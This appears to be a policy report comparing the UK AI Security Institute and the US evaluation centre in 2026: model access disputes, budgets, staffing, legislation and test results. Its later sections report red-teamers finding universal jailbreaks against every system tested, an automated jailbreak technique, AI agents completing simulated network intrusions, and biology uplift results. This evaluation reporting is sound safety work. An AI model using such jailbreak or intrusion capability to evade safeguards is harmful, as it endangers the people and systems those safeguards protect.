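Anthropic's launch post and the director of the UK AI Security Institute both support the Financial Times report that the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The post described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said Anthropic was working with the US government to admit more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. The director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute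 tests*. Accounts by Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, by Jones and by ITPro's Ross Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, add little independent support because they all draw on the Financial Times.

Ruberry reported fears in Britain that in the future only the US government would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report, but said that the institute was still collaborating closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". OpenAI was evidently still cooperating, because the institute tested its new Astra model the week the company released it.

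On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), published in Deccan Chronicle. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

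The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security argument has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first, and American officials could reasonably want to fix their own systems before others learned of the weaknesses. Finance ministers and central bankers had held crisis meetings about an earlier Mythos model for similar reasons. But the UK institute belongs to a close ally and had already tested several of these companies' models. The delay could also mean losing access before release, since a British test that has to wait for the American review will often start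 too late if the company launches the model soon after that review.

The meaning of "before release" is uncertain for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released it to American organisations but to nobody in Britain, so the institute could in principle have examined it before any British customer used it, which is the moment that matters most to a British minister.

The claim of a standing policy is harder to judge because the press accounts give no dates for the American reviews. The UK institute had received the first Mythos model early and tested Astra in its launch week. Both facts fit the policy if American reviewers had finished first each time.

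How far each company went along with the request is also uncertain. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, citing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 25 September, Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched three days earlier. The article said this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

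This second refusal is much less certain than the first. It rests on Politico's report of a request, which does not prove that a company followed the request for a given model, and neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model confirmed to have been withheld. The other three may have been withheld too, and there is no confirmed case for OpenAI.

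Butcher writes that the White House caused Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1, but the model launched more than three weeks before anyone reported the White House's request. The White House may have asked earlier, since the official referred to a standing policy and Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the government. Or Anthropic may have held the model back on its own initiative, perhaps with the June ban in mind.

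Butcher calls the White House's message an order, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. A company might not have felt much difference, since the government had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models only three months before. Two people familiar with the matter also told CNBC that the administration decides which organisations get early access to the two companies' frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation in that scheme voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

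On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters interpreted this as a softer line on international safety work and noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

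Butcher, who also drew on The Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. He lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so at first one newspaper was the only source for the news.

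Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the real interruption may have been longer. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted about 40 days, counting from the launch to the reported reversal. The reversal gave permission to share models, but neither Reuters nor Butcher named one that the institute had received since. Relations with Anthropic had not broken down. On 23 October the company published its study of the August testing incident alongside an independent report on the institute's website. That work concerned Mythos 5, which the institute had already tested.

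Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into work that depends less on early access, such as helping British firms that check AI systems and studying ways to identify and trace AI agents. A British law requiring developers to share their models would solve only part of the problem. It could apply to companies that do business in Britain but could not bind the White House, so a company might face opposite demands from two governments.

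### What a private evaluator can see

Anthropic has shown at least one private evaluator far more of its internal workings than the UK institute is known to have seen. In 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can work on their own, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, which set out how dangerous the company believed its models were and why. For the review, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

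METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in particular the danger from AI that automates research. The evaluators saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

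METR and the government testers ask partly different questions. Testing a model can show whether it can break into a network. To judge whether the company's safety argument is sound, or whether employees follow their own rules, an evaluator needs internal documents and people to question. METR has had both at Anthropic. The UK institute has had models with the safeguards off, but no information about how developers train them. Government testers have the advantage of secret knowledge, which the US centre can now use in classified settings.

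The METR arrangement would also make it harder for Anthropic to argue that no government tester could ever have similar access. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their training methods private, but Anthropic evidently thinks it can manage the risk of exposing them with six outsiders inside the company. National security might still be a reason to exclude foreign officials, as the White House argued in September, but it would not apply to the US centre.

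### How each country does on access

In the spring of 2024, Britain's institute still lacked much of the predicted access to models before release, because most of the leading developers were withholding it. From the joint tests at the end of that year until the summer of 2026, it mostly had that access. By May 2026 it had tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had received Mythos while Anthropic was keeping it from the public.

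Pre-release access failed again in September 2026, certainly for one model and perhaps for four. The skeptics were right that voluntary access could fail, but they had mainly worried about unwilling companies. The interruption showed that access can fail even when a company is willing, because the UK institute tests mostly American models and the American government can object.

The US centre has a better record on access, though the public can check less of it. For 20 months it had announced agreements with only two developers, but since May 2026 it has had five. Developers often remove the safeguards for its tests, and the White House request that delayed the British testers gave American reviewers priority. This record meets the access standard, but NIST did not name the models in its 40 evaluations, so outsiders cannot compare them with the companies' launches to see how many major models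 the centre missed.

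## Money, staff and leadership

The two bodies' funding has differed widely from the start. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, while Congress has given the US centre $10 million a year. The figures are not quite comparable, because the US figure excludes a loan and the British figure does not show the value of the public supercomputers the institute can use.

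### Budgets from 2023 to 2026

Britain had a large head start in funding. Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million in 2023, enough to run the institute for a year and a half at its present level of funding. The American institute began that autumn inside an agency that was short of money and soon froze hiring.

Congress gave the American body $10 million for each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years, the centre's signed agreements with developers rose from zero to five. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording for 2026, which directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's work on AI but only "up to" $10 million to the centre, the part of NIST that tests frontier models.

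The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. The loan covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Its official purpose, which is narrower than the centre's full remit, is to pay for evaluation tools, tests of models and their safeguards, and advice on how federal agencies can adopt AI securely. IFP counts the loan as part of the centre's budget because this work overlaps with what the centre already has to do. Half the loan plus the yearly appropriation comes to about $15 million a year.

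Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* used the $15 million figure in July 2026 and concluded that the UK institute had almost six times the centre's funding. In November the Associated Press, in a report on ABC News, used the $10 million figure and put American funding at about one-eighth of the British. Each ratio is correct for the American figure it uses. The exchange rate used here to check them comes from a 2025 policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which converts £100 million to about $125 million. At $1.25 to the pound, £66 million is $82.5 million. The table also shows the result at $1.35 and adds three larger American budgets that officials or lawmakers proposed in 2026.

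| American budget | Amount | UK funding as a multiple, at $1.25 | At $1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $10m | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Appropriation plus half the loan | $15m | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Bill before the House | $20m a year | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27m | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Withdrawn amendment to the bill | $100m a year | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Counting the loan lowers the multiple by a third, while valuing the pound at $1.35 instead of $1.25 raises it by only 8%, so most of the disagreement between the two reports comes from the loan. In absolute terms, though, the loan closes only $5 million of a gap of more than $70 million.

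The second year of the loan ended on 30 September 2026, between the two reports. Unless the centre had some of that money left over, it was back to $10 million a year by the time the Associated Press made its calculation, and the gap had widened since the summer.

Some of the British money pays for the institute's own research on making AI safer and for grants to outside researchers, for which it can draw on more than £15 million. A comparison of the two testing budgets alone would therefore probably show a smaller gap. However, the institute also has an advantage in computing, with priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use the same machines, so that sum should not be added to its budget, but an American tester would have to pay for similar access or borrow it from another department. The advantage is greatest for research and for models that the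 institute can run itself. When it tests an unreleased commercial model, the heaviest computing usually runs on the developer's servers.

### Staff and pay

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, whereas in June 2023 Ian Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher in the whole department. Most of the leaders the institute listed in mid-2026 came from outside the civil service. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The exception was the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

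This is good evidence against the fear that governments could not hire such people at all. Hogarth had called recruitment the taskforce's hardest problem. The institute, which describes itself as "like a startup in the government", largely solved it.

The American centre has struggled more with the size of its staff than with their quality. Transformer reports that many regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But the article also says the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the American centre employs only dozens of people. A body that size has trouble covering cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and foreign models at once, and each departure makes this harder. The Associated Press reports that some staff have left but does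 not say how many.

Pay is part of the explanation. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. The government can pay senior scientists more through special appointments, but a leading researcher in a private laboratory might earn five times as much. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that recruiting for government is hard, and harder still when experts could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted the centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", and agreed that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

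Tours of duty make low pay easier to accept, because a researcher gives up only a year or two of a private salary. But they also mean that staff leave regularly, and a tester who has learned to draw out a model's full abilities takes much of that skill with them. The centre would therefore need money to keep hiring even if it never grew.

### Threatened cuts and actual cuts

The American centre has been through two rounds of alarming news about NIST. In the first, Fortune reported in February 2025 that up to 500 dismissals were planned. The institute survived, and its appropriation stayed the same for that year and the next, although flat funding is still a strain when salaries and the number of models to test are rising.

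The second round came with the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which would reduce NIST's funding from $1,847 million to $854 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for the hearing at which Kratsios spoke, puts the fall at 53.8%. Of the $993 million reduction, $663 million is the removal of one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026, so NIST's continuing work would lose well under half its funding. Another $175 million comes from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers.

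The threat is clearer in NIST's main research account, which pays for the centre. Excluding one-time projects, the request would cut the account from about $844 million to $729 million, or almost 14%. The House's spending bill would provide a similar amount, $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies Summary*.

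The administration wanted the centre to grow even though this account was shrinking. The request would raise the centre's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, and pay for 34 new posts in AI, a very large addition to a staff in the dozens. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would support research and published evaluations of frontier models, including work on AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would cut NIST's work on measuring biotechnology by $19 million and its work on quantum technology by $28 million.

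A budget request is only a proposal to Congress. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, and on 8 November the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

### What enough capacity would cost

IFP worked out two budgets for the centre in 2026 by listing the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had assigned to it and estimating the staff needed for each. On the "limited" budget of $26 million a year, the centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write some baseline standards, but would have little time for industry or partners abroad. On the "equipped" budget of $84 million, it would carry out every task on the list, test more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies.

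The method is simple enough to follow. IFP starts from the $195,200 salary and multiplies it by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's own accounts, to cover benefits and running costs. Each technical employee then costs about $350,000 a year. The four areas of work in the equipped budget add up to $52 million:

- $24.6 million for developing tests and standards
- $13.7 million for running the tests and following developments in AI
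- $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries
- $3.5 million for bringing AI expertise into government

At $350,000 each, that is roughly 150 people. The remaining $32 million covers managers and support staff, other overheads (10%), outside contracts and grants (10%), and computing (8%).

Two of these assumptions look optimistic. IFP expects a set of tests, once built, to last for many years without major changes, so that engineers can move on to other work. But a test becomes much less useful to officials once most new models can pass it, which may happen far sooner. The computing allowance is also less than $6 million. That may be enough while developers run their own models during tests, but it would not be if the centre had to run many large models itself.

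The Federation of American Scientists' memo describes a more ambitious body, with 80 to 150 technical staff, that would warn the president directly of emergencies. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year after that. The memo includes set-up money because it assumes that some tests need a model's weights. To protect the weights from foreign intelligence services, it proposes a building with computers cut off from outside networks. Most of the expense would be for security, and the cluster itself could be small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models in 2024.

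The two estimates agree fairly well on how many people a centre needs but differ on what to build for them. If the low ends of the Federation's cost and staffing ranges go together, and the high ends do too, its centre would cost between $840,000 and just over $1 million a year per technical employee. IFP's equipped centre would cost about $560,000. The UK institute costs at most $825,000, assuming 100 staff and the lower exchange rate, and possibly much less, because it employs more than 100.

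IFP's $84 million is also almost exactly the British budget, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems because IFP checked its staffing levels against the UK institute's. The estimate shows what a body like the British one would cost the United States, but doesn't establish whether the British one is big enough. IFP's strongest finding is that the limited version would cost $26 million. By IFP's reckoning, the centre has therefore been running on 40% to 60% of the minimum it needs to contribute meaningfully to the government's own plan.

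IFP suggests several ways for the administration to find money without waiting for Congress. NIST's leaders could redirect money from the main research account, since they have wide discretion over roughly 70% of it. The Commerce Department could use its fund for one-off investments, and other agencies could lend staff to the centre or pay it for tests. The first option offers by far the most money, but it would take more from laboratories that already face a cut.

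### The director's post in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the US centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) wrote instead that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked somebody else. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

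Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a risk to the supply chain. No official gave this as the reason, though it fits the timing. If it is right, the episode could hurt recruitment as well as costing the centre its director. Most people who have worked on frontier models did so at a handful of companies, and researchers there could now wonder whether a dispute between their employer and the White House would rule them out of a job at the centre.

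The department's second choice, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had earlier been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official told the outlet that the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring.

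In a letter published in August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats 2026). But elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall resigned, and he offered no evidence of his own that the White House forced him out. Johnson could get no further details from the department, so the reason remains unknown.

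Arvind Raman then became acting director. Raman, a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in as head of NIST less than three weeks before and now held both jobs. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the centre still had none sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its report. Two White House officials were informally helping to run the centre after Lutnick invited them to do so in about April, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised.

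The leadership of Britain's institute changed in the same year. By September Henry de Zoete had taken over from Beaumont, the interim director. On 23 September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of the month for personal reasons. Leung would remain at the institute as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. By October The Guardian was describing Irving as a former chief scientist.

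The institute changed its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist in about four months, which is a lot for a body whose standing depends on technical judgement. These changes were less disruptive than the American ones. The institute had a new director in place, Leung kept a role there, and more than 100 technical staff could carry on with the tests. In Washington, the much smaller team had no director and was waiting to learn who would run it and from where.

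### The bill before Congress

No law established either body, so a minister or cabinet secretary can reshape one without a vote. Some members of the US Congress have been trying to change that since at least 2024, when the House Science Committee approved a bill to create a similar centre (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). The bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*), did not become law.

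Obernolte tried again on 18 June 2026 with the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which had sponsors from both parties. In February, four senators had introduced a related bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026), and the Senate had sent it to committee.

The House Science Committee worked from a revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The amendment would place the centre in NIST by law and require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The centre could exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, and so could learn from the British one. It would have no power to regulate, and the arrangement would expire after five years.

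Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. It would not have prevented most of the trouble of 2026. The secretary would still appoint the director, and nothing in the text protects a director from being dismissed after four days. Fifteen well-paid experts would be valuable to a small centre, but IFP's equipped version needs about ten times as many technical staff, and the centre would have to hire most of them on ordinary federal terms.

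The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress decides actual spending in separate appropriations bills. The sum is lower than both the president's request and IFP's limited budget. Obernolte himself called it "insufficient" when the committee met on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that the figure would be clearer before the full House voted. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 experts, for much the same reason.

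Hardly anyone at the markup seems to have opposed more money for the centre. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that it was important to fund the centre adequately, and Roll Call reports that he favoured a higher figure. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for Obernolte's amendment. She withdrew an amendment of her own on appropriations and the repayment of loans.

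Transformer gives a more practical explanation than uncertainty about the right amount. A House rule barred the bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. The article says this rule stopped the funding amendments before they were formally introduced, but the House Science Committee's official record lists Obernolte's as offered and withdrawn. The ceiling may still have been the reason for the withdrawal. Babin hinted at something similar when he warned against authorising the centre in a way that could "undermine future progress on the bill".

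The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. Obernolte said at the July hearing that the right figure would probably be close to $100 million a year, the amount that he and the Democrat Lori Trahan had put in a draft of a much broader AI law. Most Democrats objected to that draft because it would also override many state laws on AI.

In early December 2026, the committee's record still showed the bill as reported to the House and the $100 million amendment as withdrawn. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

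### The verdict on resources

Britain's institute meets the resources yardstick. It has had steady funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to large public computers, and there is no sign that a shortage of any of these stopped it from testing a model a developer had offered. Turnover among its senior staff in 2026 could weaken it later.

The United States does not meet the yardstick of enough staff and money year after year. Its centre has had a flat $10 million, a temporary loan and three heads in four months, and the government has asked Congress to more than double its budget. Still, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the skeptics who expected a lack of money to stop the testing altogether were wrong.

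## What the tests found and how far they can be trusted

Officials can learn more from a test that a model passes than from one it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have stopped the model too early or set the task up badly. But a model that does well in one setting may still do worse in another.

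Most of the public evidence comes from Britain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, presented in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models released up to October of that year. In most tests, AISI ran each model on each task ten times. It charted the best score any model had reached by a given date, without naming the models or companies. Readers can therefore follow overall progress, but they cannot compare AISI's result for a particular model with the developer's own.

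### Inspect, the institute's test software

The UK institute wrote its own test software, called Inspect, and released the code in April 2024 for anyone to use. To build a test in Inspect, a researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model and a rule for scoring the results. The procedure may be one question and one answer, or a long session in which the model writes and runs code. The researcher can score results by exact match or have a second model grade them. Researchers can run the same test on models from different companies and read a log of what each model did.

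AISI has kept adding to the software. It published dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024, tools for isolating AI agents from other computers in August 2025, and more of the software behind its own research in June 2026. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software lets one group repeat another's test exactly, which is hard to do from a written description. Outsiders cannot repeat the institute's most sensitive tests, because it withholds the details to prevent misuse.

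The logs are useful because a pass rate does not show why a model failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts of the institute's own tests and found problems such as refusals and faults in the use of software tools. Both lower the pass rate without showing that the model lacked the ability.

### Hacking tests, from puzzles to whole networks

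The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a short piece of hidden text, the "flag". In its first published results, AISI (2024) reported that the most capable models solved more than half of a set aimed at high-school students. Later that year, the US AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on Cybench, a public collection of such challenges, and its staff also reviewed transcripts.

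The UK institute grades its own challenges by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later, the best models averaged 50% on these tasks, and the institute had tested the first model to complete any expert tasks, which normally require at least ten years' experience.

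These challenges mostly test skills separately, while a real attacker has to string many steps together and recover when one fails. Cyber ranges test both abilities. The institute's Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine stages of one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but rarely the other two, and the institute concluded that they still struggled with realistic multi-step attacks.

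That conclusion was out of date within four months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute had planted a route through the network and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to follow it to the end. The model finished in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before.

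| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

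For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Yellow reports three successes in ten attempts and gentic.news reports two. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even the rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. On expert capture-the-flag tasks, gentic.news reports 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, which is also close to a tie.

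The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as the institute's hardest to date, with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were below about 78%, 12 successes in 12 runs would happen less than one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth.

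The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

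The institute tested these models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. No security team was watching the network or responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. The test network, Zero Energy, is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The institute says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much.

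A private test of GPT-6 Astra had somewhat different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers may mean different things by a hardened target. Irregular's results also point to a weakness that Zero Energy was not designed to reveal. The model averaged 100% on Irregular's individual network attack challenges but only 52% on evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A live security team might therefore have made a large difference to the Zero Energy result.

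### What a cheap test would have missed

A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers let it use. Testers measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and usually stop a run at a fixed limit to keep costs down. Until recently, the limit seemed harmless. The AI Security Institute explained in March 2026 that earlier models lost track of the task or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly added cost without improving their results.

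AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, shows how much a low token limit can now understate a model's ability. It measures the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, based on estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million.

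An official who saw only the small-budget result would have concluded that the model could be relied on for jobs of about 40 minutes, when it could usually do jobs of about four hours. The institute had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, going from 40 minutes to four hours takes about a year, so the small-budget test would have put the model about a year behind its real ability. The error would have been worse on The Last Ones, where every run would have failed at 2.5 million tokens because no model completed that range with fewer than 30 million.

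Low computing limits also distort estimates of progress. Newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so for models from the past year the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third. The Trends Report had put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months, using a 50% success rate instead of 80%. AISI called that figure an upper bound and said it might be underestimating the models, partly because it had not given them as much computing as possible.

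More computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute now tests frontier models at several budgets and tries to find the point where more computing stops helping. This is sensible but expensive. The institute estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and billions on one that takes a week.

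### Biology and chemistry

The biology and chemistry tests start with knowledge and move on to practical help in a laboratory. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics like experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook the biologists at the start of 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which works out to about 61% in biology.

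In harder tests, the model must write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other models grade it from one to ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. Because an automatic grader can be wrong, the institute had some protocols tried in a laboratory, and they proved feasible.

The institute has also measured how much the models help people. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) as those who had only the internet. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, the AI group's success rate was less than 4.7 times the internet group's. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about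 54% of the AI group would have.

Writing a good protocol is very different from carrying it out. The institute says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model's help may well be the reason, but it is also possible that the most diligent novices used it most and would have done better anyway. The models of 2025 could find the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to produce a complete design.

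Some of these tests may soon be too easy. On questions about what went wrong in an experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, at about 83%. That leaves little room to distinguish a good model from a much better one.

### Attacks on safeguards

When AISI's experts attack a model's safeguards, they mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and record how long it takes to find. AISI had found one for every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

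The experts needed ten minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break that of a model released six months later. They used an already public weakness against the first model but needed a new attack for the second. Companies had therefore made progress in biology, the area they defend most heavily, but other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get through.

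More capable models were not reliably safer. Using data from a public competition, the institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The amount of work a company had put into its defences mattered most. Attackers can also succeed through persistence. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one for every 29 attempts.

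The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is a useful measure, but it varies with the expert's skill and tools. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that creates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. With such a tool, a model that once took seven hours to jailbreak might take much less time. A successful jailbreak is also not always dangerous, because the answer the attacker gets may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

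### Models acting on their own

Tests of autonomous behaviour measure what a model can do without human direction, and check whether it would do something harmful that nobody asked for. What a model can do is easier to test. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by the middle of 2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time.

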